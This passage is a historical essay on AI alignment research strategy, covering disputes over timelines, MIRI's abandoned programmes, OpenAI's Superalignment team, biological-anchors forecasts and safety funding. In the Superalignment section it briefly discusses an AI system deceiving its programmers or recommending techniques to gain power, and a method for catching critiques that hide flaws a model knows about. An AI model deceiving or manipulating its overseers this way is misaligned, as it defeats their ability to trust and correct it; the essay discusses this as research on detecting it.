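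He put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10% and argued that this was enough to make it the largest focus of alignment research. Researchers could start immediately because they already had simple versions of such systems. He also argued that there was a limit to how much they could lose by guessing wrong about the details. If the most likely design has a one-in-four chance of being right, working on it today gives about a quarter of the expected benefit of knowing the design in advance. Waiting for certainty would therefore make the first hours of work at most four times as productive.

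Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work might be worth ten times as much if AI arrived within fifteen years, since few other people would have had time to contribute. AGI was also most likely to resemble existing systems if it arrived that soon. By this reasoning, someone who thought AGI was probably forty years away could still choose to work on current methods.

MIRI's researchers replied that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano thought this was far too confident, because it is very hard to show that no solution exists. He added that if they were right, the world needed to know, because developers would have to coordinate to avoid building such systems.

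Christiano always valued theory as well as experiments. He later left OpenAI, and in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, he said his main reason was that he wanted to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment. He and MIRI disagreed about which kind of AI a theory should describe.

Experts still disagree about whether human-level AI will resemble current models. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be roughly a language model of the time with some improvements, while four expected something quite different. Two of the seven thought researchers should concentrate on current models however likely these were to lead to human-level AI, because nobody can study a system that does not exist. Overly theoretical argument was among the mistakes the interviewees most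 often attributed to the safety community, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview to defend it.

### A ten-year programme against a two-year one

An invented example shows how much of this dispute timelines could settle. Suppose a theory programme takes ten years and then averts 30 units of harm. An experimental programme takes two years and averts 10. There is money for only one, and an unfinished programme averts nothing. Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives within ten years, and ignore for now the chance that it arrives within two. The expected benefits are

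theory = 30 × (1 − *p*)

experiments = 10

The two programmes avert the same number of expected units when *p* = 2/3. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years should fund the theory, which averts 15 expected units against 10 for the experiments. Someone who gives it an 80% chance should fund the experiments, because the theory then averts only 6. These two people can disagree about what to fund even if they have the same values and the same opinion of both programmes.

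The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change, however:

| Change to the example | Value of *p* above which experiments win |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| AGI has a 10% chance of arriving within two years | 70% |
| Unfinished theory still averts a fifth of its 30 units | 83% |
| Theory has only an even chance of applying to the AGI that people build | 33% |
| Experiments avert ten times as much if AGI arrives within ten years | 17% |

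If an unfinished theory averts at least a third of its 30 units, experiments never overtake it, because even the incomplete version is worth at least 10. The last row uses Christiano's guess that early work matters ten times as much, and it has the lowest threshold in the table. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) uses "leverage" for the impact work would have in a given scenario and argues that funders must weigh it alongside the scenario's probability. The title implies that Christiano's factor of ten should not simply be assumed.

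The most important question is whether the theory would apply. In 2017 Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical safety research, put the chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help people build aligned AI at about 10%. If the 30 units depend on that chance, the theory's expected value is at most 3 units, less than that of the experiments on every timeline. Dewey knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of this kind had helped anyone predict or repair a real AI system. Soares replied that basic theory often shows engineers which tools to use, as Shannon's and Turing's work did, and that small early design decisions can cause problems for decades. His example was the way the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, a choice from the early 1970s that still causes security flaws.

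So the most important number in the example concerns evidence, although it partly depends on the timeline. Dewey thought the theory was especially unlikely to apply if AGI came soon, because AGI would then probably resemble existing machine learning. A shorter timeline therefore weakens the case for the theory both by leaving less time to finish it and by making it less likely to apply.

### MIRI's two changes of strategy

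MIRI's leaders eventually gave up on the programme they had begun in 2017. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He did not know whether the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory was to blame. They gave up partly because they were moving too slowly, given how far off they thought AGI might be. Soares wrote that alignment research was working under a deadline, and that a sufficiently slow project was worth abandoning for one with a real chance. The institute continued its older agent-foundations work.

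The dispute was about more than timelines. MIRI's leaders dropped their own programme because of time pressure, but their opinion of other programmes did not change. Instead of taking up experiments on existing models, MIRI remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives and expected its next directions to look unlike those popular elsewhere.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its reasons included the release of GPT-4, which had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and the public's surprising willingness to listen. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and they now wanted governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. One staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that MIRI's advantage still lay in research and that it should do more empirical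 work to support regulation.

A poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023 found a median forecast of nine years to AGI and a mean of 14.6, with one outlier at 52. If each person named the date by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, the typical researcher put the chance of AGI within ten years at slightly more than 50%. In the unmodified example, that is too low to justify abandoning the theory. The change was justified only if the researchers also took into account the poor results of the previous years or had doubts about the theory itself.

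The agent-foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". In August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for a little over a month. Some readers of the announcement objected to the logic. One asked why MIRI, if it wanted a pause in AI development, would not support the research needed during the pause. A reply on MIRI's behalf explained that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in this team's approach to keep supporting it.

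By the end of the year MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". Mathematical theory lost its main institutional home because MIRI's leaders stopped believing in it, not because MIRI lacked money. It had about $16 million in reserves, enough for roughly two years.

Rough data on the wider field point the same way. A genealogy of AI safety research directions, compiled in 2026, catalogues 323 events, such as new organisations, papers and grants. Work on foundations and strategy accounts for 67% of the events from 2005 to 2013 (six of only nine) and 6% of those from 2024 to 2026. Technical safety research had risen to about 60% by the later period. These figures count the events the compiler collected, not the volume of research, and the compiler covered recent years in much more detail. The same compiler found that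 agent-foundations papers were still appearing after the organisations had moved on.

Experimental alignment won acceptance partly because it was useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model on the ratings, began as a safety technique and is now a standard part of building commercial language models. By the genealogy's count, papers matching its search terms rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Many of the researchers who wrote them presumably had no interest in existential risk. The technique became respectable because it made products better, so shorter timelines and new evidence of danger cannot fully explain its acceptance.

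### Superalignment's four-year deadline

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, warned that superintelligence could arrive that decade and might lead to human extinction. It announced a new team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, that aimed to solve the core technical problems of alignment within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that date. Unusually, a footnote made success depend on the team providing evidence that convinced the machine-learning and safety communities it had solved the problem.

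The plan was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Leike explained why in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He thought a fast takeoff was reasonably likely. If AI systems began to improve week by week, human researchers could not keep up, but automated ones might do the equivalent of thousands of years of work every week.

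This broke directly with MIRI's agenda. Soares and Fallenstein had also expected machines to take over much of computer science, so they had chosen problems that people could not safely delegate to them. A machine with an incentive to deceive its programmers is a bad choice to research how to prevent deception. Leike accepted that a misaligned system might recommend a technique because it would give the system more power, and that his team would have to distinguish such a system from an honest one. But he thought people could manage this, since alignment research is easier to evaluate than to produce.

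He also described a way to measure whether AI assistance made the evaluation reliable. Researchers take an answer and make a second version with a subtle flaw. They train one copy of a model to tell the two versions apart and ask another copy to write a critique of the flawed one. If, to use invented numbers, the first copy detects the flaw 90% of the time and the critiques mention it only 50% of the time, the model has information about the flaw that its critiques leave out. A gap that large would be a serious warning, while a small gap would be somewhat reassuring. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, worried that the training might reward critiques that merely sounded good to people. Leike agreed that this was an important concern and wanted to find out by experiment how often it happened.

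The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported from half a dozen anonymous sources that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. Managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips, and nobody had told the team whether the 20% meant an equal amount each year or a large amount at the end. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

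OpenAI's stated timeline had been short, and the team had official standing, a famous leader and a publicly announced budget, but none of this secured its resources in a company with products to launch. According to Kahn's sources, the team lost the only person with enough influence to argue for its share when Sutskever stopped working after the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. Altman and Greg Brockman answered Leike by promising rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which put much more weight on models then in development than on methods for future ones. This approach again favoured experiments on existing systems, this time over a programme that was also largely experimental but looked further ahead.

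### When two years is too long

Forecasts soon became short enough that the two-year programme in the example might also finish too late. In January 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research wrote in *What's the short timeline plan?* that AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027. He worried that nobody had published a detailed plan for that case. A few people had listed sensible measures, but he thought these were inadequate given the stakes. The question was now what a company could do with methods it already had. Some researchers responded by studying how to use AI systems safely without first establishing that the systems are trustworthy.

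The same pressure affects interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Interpretability researchers experiment on real models, but their most ambitious goal, a full explanation of how a model works, could take as long as any theory. Interest has grown quickly, with the genealogy's count of papers rising from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Leike supported the work but had limited expectations for it. He told AXRP that interpretability had not yet produced a decisive result on language models and was neither necessary nor sufficient for alignment. He explained that networks learn whatever computation is efficient, and that a single artificial neuron often represents many unrelated concepts.

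Researchers have since made some progress on that last obstacle with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activations into a larger set of features that are easier to interpret. But researchers still have to explain how the features work together, and a sceptic with a two-year timeline can reasonably doubt that they will finish in time.

### Automated researchers and the return of theory

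Leike's plan is most promising for faults that researchers can already measure, such as a model's tendency to give users the answers they want to hear, because an automated researcher can try a method, check the score and try again. MIRI's agenda was about dangers for which nobody had such a score.

Without a score, somebody has to judge the research, and the plan then rests on Leike's claim that evaluating research is easier than doing it. He was talking about finished papers with results. Choosing between proposals is harder because nobody has run the experiments yet. Expert opinion is also an uncertain standard, and Leike himself had warned that alignment researchers disagree too much for their judgments to serve as the truth. If an automated researcher cannot recognise a promising proposal, people will have to choose its problems, and they will not be able to choose thousands of years'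 worth of work each week.

Mathematics may be an exception. AI systems can already prove theorems, including olympiad problems, in the proof-checking language Lean. A computer can check every step of such a proof, so people can accept it from a system they do not trust. That removes part of Soares and Fallenstein's objection to delegation. If AI reduced the ten-year theory programme to two years, theory would avert 30 units, compared with 10 for the experiments, and the ranking would no longer depend on *p*.

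In April 2025, Vladimir Nesov had made a broader version of this argument in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. He wrote that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda can direct a capable future AI toward the right questions, and that without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment. It can therefore make sense to work on problems that humans alone would not solve for decades. Short timelines usually count against such work because AI would arrive before the theory is finished, but on Nesov's argument, that AI might finish it. A commenter on the departure of MIRI's theorists had similarly wanted their research ready for a period when AI could help.

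A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that the theorem describes a safe machine. Much of MIRI's agenda was trying to work out what the theorems should be. Soares and Fallenstein warned in 2014 against delegating a crucial task before understanding exactly what it was. If six of the ten years go into stating the problems correctly, and AI shortens only the other four, the programme still takes at least six years.

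## How one large funder acted on its forecasts, 2016–2026

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has been the largest funder of AI safety for most of the past decade. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Its staff published forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive and explained how those dates affected their priorities, so we can compare their forecasts with their spending.

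### How Karnofsky reached 10%

Holden Karnofsky's estimate of at least a 10% chance within twenty years came mostly from private conversations. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) begins with surveys and trends, but he found neither very informative. He thought the most useful survey answers came from the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, whose median year for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2024 and whose mean was 2034. But he suspected that most of them had answered off the cuff, and that people willing to answer were unusually enthusiastic.

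He put more weight on long discussions with three machine-learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They asked whether AI would need a very large number of specialised inventions or only a few general ones. Deep learning had made the second more plausible. In a standard image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Related methods were also working on speech, Atari games and Go.

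The three advisers and three other researchers then worked on a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. The list was not clearly long, several of the problems might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the researchers' estimates suggested a chance of 10% or more. Karnofsky said he would have given a lower figure if the list had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers had given lower odds.

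Outsiders could not check any of this, because the researchers had not published the list and the conversations were undocumented. Karnofsky described the advisers as close friends who were still fairly junior. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared the following month, had six authors, including all three advisers. The advisers who helped supply the forecast that made safety research look urgent therefore also helped write the agenda that made it look feasible.

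In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky admitted that he might be in an "echo chamber". He had requested 35 conversations with researchers he did not know well and held 25, making a particular effort to find sceptics. He met fewer strong sceptics than he expected. But a few prominent researchers who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk, so this check had the same weakness as the surveys.

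Some people told Karnofsky to discount the forecasts heavily because AI researchers had raised false alarms before. He relied on his colleague Luke Muehlhauser's history of AI forecasts and concluded that researchers had overestimated progress in at least one period, and that Open Philanthropy might well have believed them at the time. But researchers had been fairly cautious since the 1970s, so he applied only a moderate discount. He also rejected a very high burden of proof, because two transitions of the size he had in mind, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, had happened within the past 10,000 years.

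That record shows that researchers had become more careful, but not that they could predict when a breakthrough would happen. Karnofsky accepted that trying to forecast this might be futile. Ten years later, halfway through the twenty-year period he considered, his 10% estimate looks cautious compared with the forecasts of Lifland and colleagues.

### What the date added to the case

Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Karnofsky thought that even a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years made it more important than the funder's other causes, because the stakes were so much higher. He considered the risks neglected because few of the many people working on AI were trying to reduce them.

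His main reservation had been tractability. He used to think that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that early technical work would probably be irrelevant. A real chance of arrival within twenty years weakened that argument. His conversations had also persuaded him that researchers could do useful work however long transformative AI took to arrive, so his case for funding the field did not rest only on his forecast.

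Karnofsky said that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was negligible, he would still have considered AI important enough to be a focus area, but would not have ranked it as highly. His estimate of the stakes was enough to make AI a focus area, and the forecast raised its priority.

His values also affected which AI problems he chose. Karnofsky thought the economic effects of automation were hard to predict and could be very good, but he saw a risk of greater inequality and worse job prospects. He was less inclined to fund work on that risk because he thought such harms would probably develop gradually and be less extreme, and that they already received somewhat more attention. Someone mainly concerned with workers could accept his 10% forecast and still object to that choice.

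At first the funder put staff time into the priority more than money. Karnofsky saw few projects ready for a grant, and he wanted to spend the year talking to researchers and preparing for later grants.

### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, replaced the conversations with a model that other people could inspect. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when a developer would be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI (TAI). *Grokking Bioanchors*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, explains the steps in the model.

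The first step was to estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. Cotra used the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has no single answer, so she used six, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Weight | Arithmetic operations needed (median) |
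|---|---|---|
| A brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 5% | 10²⁸ |
| Neural network, short horizon | 15% | 10³² |
| Genome | 10% | 10³³ |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Neural network, long horizon | 20% | 10³⁷ |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ |
| Much more than the anchors suggest | 10% | – |

For the three neural-network anchors, Cotra assumed a system that computes about as fast as a brain and is otherwise built like the networks of 2020. These anchors differ in their "horizon", roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the system better or worse. A short horizon ranges from one second to about seventeen minutes, and a long one from about twelve days to 32 years. For the genome anchor, she assumed the same speed but only as many adjustable numbers as there are bytes in human DNA. For the evolutionary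 anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm.

Cotra then estimated how quickly this computation would become affordable. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. After 2025, she expected the largest training budgets to double every two years until they reached 1% of the biggest national economy.

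These trends multiply. Over ten years, the falling price lets each dollar buy 16 times as much computation. If better algorithms also halve the computation a task requires every two and a half years, that requirement falls 16-fold over the decade. With a budget 32 times as large, a developer can then afford a project about 8,000 times as demanding as before (16 × 16 × 32).

The last step was to compare the two estimates for each year. The model gave about an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050. She expected the model to overstate the chances in the first few years, when data or regulation might hold developers back, and to understate them later, when somebody might have found another way to build it.

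Eliezer Yudkowsky thought Cotra's method was fundamentally mistaken, because he expected developers to reach AGI in some way that made her quantities meaningless. He also cited "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that forecasts always put strong AI about thirty years away, as Cotra's did. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky answered that the model was meant to provide a loose upper limit on how long AGI would take. He argued that if a crude and expensive route becomes affordable by some date, people will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one by then. He added that people who accepted the same analysis had reached very different median forecasts, from fifteen years or less to his own forty.

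### A forecast about twenty years too late

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. She gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. AI systems had improved on some benchmarks faster than forecasters predicted, but her most important reason was that she had changed her mind about what a system would have to do to be transformative.

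Much of the ten-year change in Cotra's forecast came from rethinking the problem. She had been imagining AI that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of AI research. If people needed ten years to build an artificial scientist, automated researchers that made the field ten times as fast would cut that to one year. Such researchers also might not need to master unfamiliar skills quickly, so short-horizon training, which takes less compute, looked more likely to work.

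Even 2040 now looks late to many forecasters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), published on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, found that Cotra had been nearly right about spending and the price of computation. Her serious mistake was about algorithms, which she had expected to improve by about 30% a year. They improved by about 200% a year. Over ten years, the first rate makes training about 14 times as efficient and the second about 59,000 times.

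Cotra had relied mainly on one study of how quickly the computing power needed to match an old image-recognition system had fallen, and then assumed slower progress than the study reported. Later work found much faster gains at the frontier. She had acknowledged spending less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. When John Crox put measured growth rates into a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, its forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

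Astral Codex Ten presents this as encouraging for forecasters, because correcting one or two numbers fixes most of the forecast. A sceptic could find it discouraging, because the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical forecast, and nobody using it in 2020 could be sure which number was wrong.

### What the funder did with the forecast

Open Philanthropy did not formally adopt the result, and Cotra's report carried a notice that it did not represent the organisation's institutional view. But in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky called the method the biggest influence on his timelines apart from other people's opinions. He then chose a later median, about 2060, because he thought such a large claim carried a burden of proof. He did not offer a rule for setting a budget based on a median forecast.

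He mainly valued the model as an answer to people who assumed that transformative AI was nowhere close and could be ignored. In the discussion of Cotra's update, one commenter likewise saw value in showing outsiders that AI might come soon and that "it's not crazy or sci fi to think so". That comment concerns legitimacy, since a long technical report could make an early date respectable even to readers who did not accept its median estimate. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* described Cotra's project as probably more "establishment" than "contrarian".

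By 2026 the funder's leaders were much more worried about short timelines. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026), Alexander Berger wrote that people with short timelines had predicted recent progress much more accurately than he had. Berger had spent most of his time at the funder on global health and wellbeing, and had at first doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He now expected fast progress to continue by default, though he noted that such extrapolation can also drive financial bubbles.

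The funder had already set up a Short Timelines Special Projects team under Claire Zabel, who had previously led its field-building work. According to her Coefficient Giving staff profile, the team finds and carries out projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI arrives soon. Coefficient Giving told job applicants that the team would concentrate on work its other teams had not covered enough. The other AI teams still hedge across different timelines.

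In September 2026, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grants announced a much larger change in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The funder was on track to commit more than $1 billion that year to technical AI safety, security and building the field. It had committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

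The funder was also approving grants faster. A typical grant now needed approval from only one person besides the grantmaker investigating it. The funder approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, twelve days after first speaking with him. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. In 2016 Karnofsky had wanted leading researchers to work on these problems and had complained that their fields gave them little incentive to.

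Karnofsky's principles in 2016 included seeking a lot of advice and reflecting at length before any major grant, partly because a badly chosen research programme could make people take the subject less seriously. Twelve days leaves less time for both. Coefficient Giving maintained that most of its work was worth doing even if timelines turned out to be long, but a rushed mistake would be harder to excuse if they did.

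### How much money AI safety received

No single data series covers the whole decade. The only figures for the early years are rough estimates from the Centre for Effective Altruism, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and the philosopher Toby Ord. The best overview of the most recent years is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants. The figures in this table differ in scope, so readers can judge growth only by comparing rows that measure the same thing.

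| Year | Amount | Scope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9 million | All AI safety spending | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| 2019 | about $40 million | AI safety spending by effective altruist donors | 80,000 Hours |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Reducing risk from AI | Ord |
| 2022 | about $73 million | Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants | Its grants database |
| 2024 | $46 million | Open Philanthropy, technical AI safety only | Coefficient Giving |
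| 2024 | $168 million | The same funder, technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $157 million | Technical AI safety only | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | $409 million | Public grants from two funds for AI and catastrophic risks | Manifund |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Coefficient Giving |
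| 2026 | $1 billion (expected) | Catastrophic risks in general | Manifund |

The last two rows conflict. If the $1 billion covers every catastrophic risk, including pandemics, the amount for AI is smaller than the figure in the funder's own post. On either reading, the increase since 2024 is very large.

Other funders have also expanded. Manifund expects Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, to give $200 million to AI safety in 2026, up from $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund to give $64 million, up from $35 million. It also expects $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. That last figure is a guess, because the foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November.

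These totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. That spending was about $32 million across four companies in 2023, according to a rough estimate based on staff numbers and salaries.

### Money for AI ethics and public-interest work

At first, AI ethics had richer donors than AI safety. In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, Omidyar Network, the investor Reid Hoffman and others announced a $27 million fund for research on the ethics and governance of AI. That was three times the estimate for all AI safety spending that year, though the fund would pay out over several years. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon each promised up to $10 million over three years for research on fairness in AI.

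Foundations made larger promises after AI became a public issue. In November 2023, ten of them announced more than $200 million for public-interest AI work. In October 2025, a coalition called Humanity AI, led by the MacArthur Foundation and Omidyar Network, promised $500 million over five years for work on subjects such as democracy, education and labour. Several foundations took part in both announcements, so the two sums may overlap.

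The Humanity AI money comes to $100 million a year if spread evenly. Coefficient Giving committed three and a half times as much to its AI safety portfolio in 2025. The comparison is rough, because many ethics researchers are university staff whose salaries appear in neither total, and some of the coalition's money will pay for things other than research. Still, AI safety was once a much smaller field, and it now has a single donor that outspends the largest coalition on the ethics side.

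The National Science Foundation set aside $20 million for research on safe machine-learning systems in 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of it. This gave researchers a more conventional source of grants than a private funder.

### Wealth and values as rival explanations

AI safety funding may have grown simply because donors became richer and spent more on what they already cared about, with forecasts playing little part. Two episodes support this view. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by a cryptocurrency exchange, awarded about $32 million for AI safety in roughly half a year, then closed when the exchange went bankrupt, even though forecast timelines were getting shorter. Cotra's median forecast moved ten years closer that summer, yet Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety was still only $46 million in 2024.

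The wealth explanation fits the figures for 2025 less well. Coefficient Giving's total giving grew by a little over 50% that year, according to its chief executive's letter. At that rate, its grants for AI safety, security and fieldbuilding would have grown to about $250 million. They grew to $351 million, so this work received a larger share of the funder's giving. But biosecurity grants grew even faster, from $30 million to $65 million. Shorter AI timelines could explain both increases if AI makes engineered pandemics more likely, but so could a general preference for preventing catastrophes.

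Coefficient Giving said it was acting urgently because many experts, and the head of its AI grantmaking, had shortened their timelines. It also expected a wave of new donors and gave this as a second reason, since it wanted organisations to be ready to use their money. It was expanding its work on global health and farm animals too, and a forecast about AI does little to explain that expansion.

The letter also gives a reason that concerns evidence. In early 2025 the technical safety team decided that more capable models had made experiments more productive, and that researchers now lacked money and people more than useful ideas. The team invited proposals, and its grants more than tripled. This was a judgement about which research would work, and a funder could have made it without changing its forecast.

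Wealth, like evidence, is hard to separate from forecasts, because the same AI boom also enriches people who own shares in AI companies. Coefficient Giving has tried to limit one resulting conflict of interest. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would normally donate their stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that those companies' profits would not influence Coefficient Giving's policy grants.

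Donors' values most clearly explain why they responded differently to the same boom. The foundations behind Humanity AI also spent more as AI advanced, but they chose to fund democracy and labour. Their increased spending shows that a cause could attract money without a forecast of transformative AI. Forecasts do more to explain how quickly Coefficient Giving spent, since a donor who expects decades of warning has little reason to approve $10 million in twelve days.

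### Whether one funder's forecasts set the field's limits

Yudkowsky thinks the forecasts had far too much influence. In December 2025 he published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He believed that Open Philanthropy and its allies had held badly mistaken timelines and had underestimated the chance that superintelligence would be disastrous. He also believed that these views "were in control of funding" and that their holders had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He asked readers to correct him before he repeated the charge elsewhere. In the discussion he suggested that the funder's staff had not understood how hard it is to keep what funders and friends like to hear from influencing beliefs about timelines.

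Some people who replied defended the forecast. One said that Cotra had meant AI capable of making the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, and that a median of around 2050 was still reasonable for such an extreme event. Another asked whether her model had helped later forecasters who reached much shorter timelines, in which case it could have been useful even though its date was wrong.

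In another reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, on the forum LessWrong, a participant recalled a private talk in 2018, given by roughly two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that other people would conclude that AI was important to get involved in and overlook the danger. If the recollection is accurate, short timelines had some influence inside the funder's circle even while its public forecasts pointed to later dates. Researchers outside that circle would then have had a mistaken idea of which views were respectable.

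Muehlhauser, who has worked on AI at the funder for many years, wrote that it has no single institutional view. He was responding, in *lukeprog's quick takes*, to Yudkowsky's views on how to describe the danger. The funder's record partly supports his claim, since it made grants to MIRI, whose leaders were more pessimistic than Karnofsky or Cotra. The funder's best-documented doubt about MIRI came from Dewey, who questioned whether the institute's theory would ever apply to real systems.

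However, a funder can shape a field without agreeing on a date. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving lists the gaps it wants people to fill, such as better specifications of how models should behave and software to protect AI companies from theft, and says it rarely receives promising applications for such work. Somebody with a different idea of what is missing will find it harder to get funding. Coefficient Giving also funds Epoch AI, whose data on AI progress are among the evidence Berger cited for taking short timelines more seriously. In 2026 it renewed that support with $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given over the previous four.

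The funder's dominance may be declining. By Manifund's figures, it supplied about 72% of the money from the listed funders in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Both shares are approximate because some grants appear twice and one large funder has no figure for 2025. The listed funders are also less independent of one another than they appear, because Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a second donor in 2026. He is paying for $29 million of the $63 million that the fund recommended in its main round.

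## AI ethics and AI safety after the 2023 pause letter

In the spring of 2023 the argument over AI risk moved from funders' reports and online forums into the newspapers. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March. By the end of June, researchers and executives had signed two public warnings about advanced AI, critics had answered both, and the journal *Nature* had sided with the critics. Many of these critics thought AI was already dangerous, whereas earlier sceptics such as Ng and Etzioni had doubted that it would become dangerous soon.

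### The pause letter and the paper it cited

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The institute, which had organised the Puerto Rico meeting in 2015, eventually listed more than 31,000 signatures. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the institute then began to verify new names.

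The signatories based their case on existing systems, which they described as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", and the letter contains no forecast. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a similar reason for signing. Communications of the ACM quotes him as saying "we have passed a critical threshold", because machines could now converse and pretend to be human. Visible progress had made the danger feel closer, as it had for the researchers Selman described in 2015.

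The signatories shared concerns and proposals with both communities. They worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They wanted watermarks for synthetic media, legal liability for harm and public money for technical safety research. One footnote lists Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell on the risks of ever larger language models. The paper's title compares these models to parrots, which can produce fluent phrases without understanding them. Gebru and Mitchell had led AI ethics research at Google and lost their jobs there after a dispute over the paper.

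The four authors rejected the letter in a joint statement on 31 March. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking, which they had proposed themselves. But they complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations and directed attention to "imagined" digital minds (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*).

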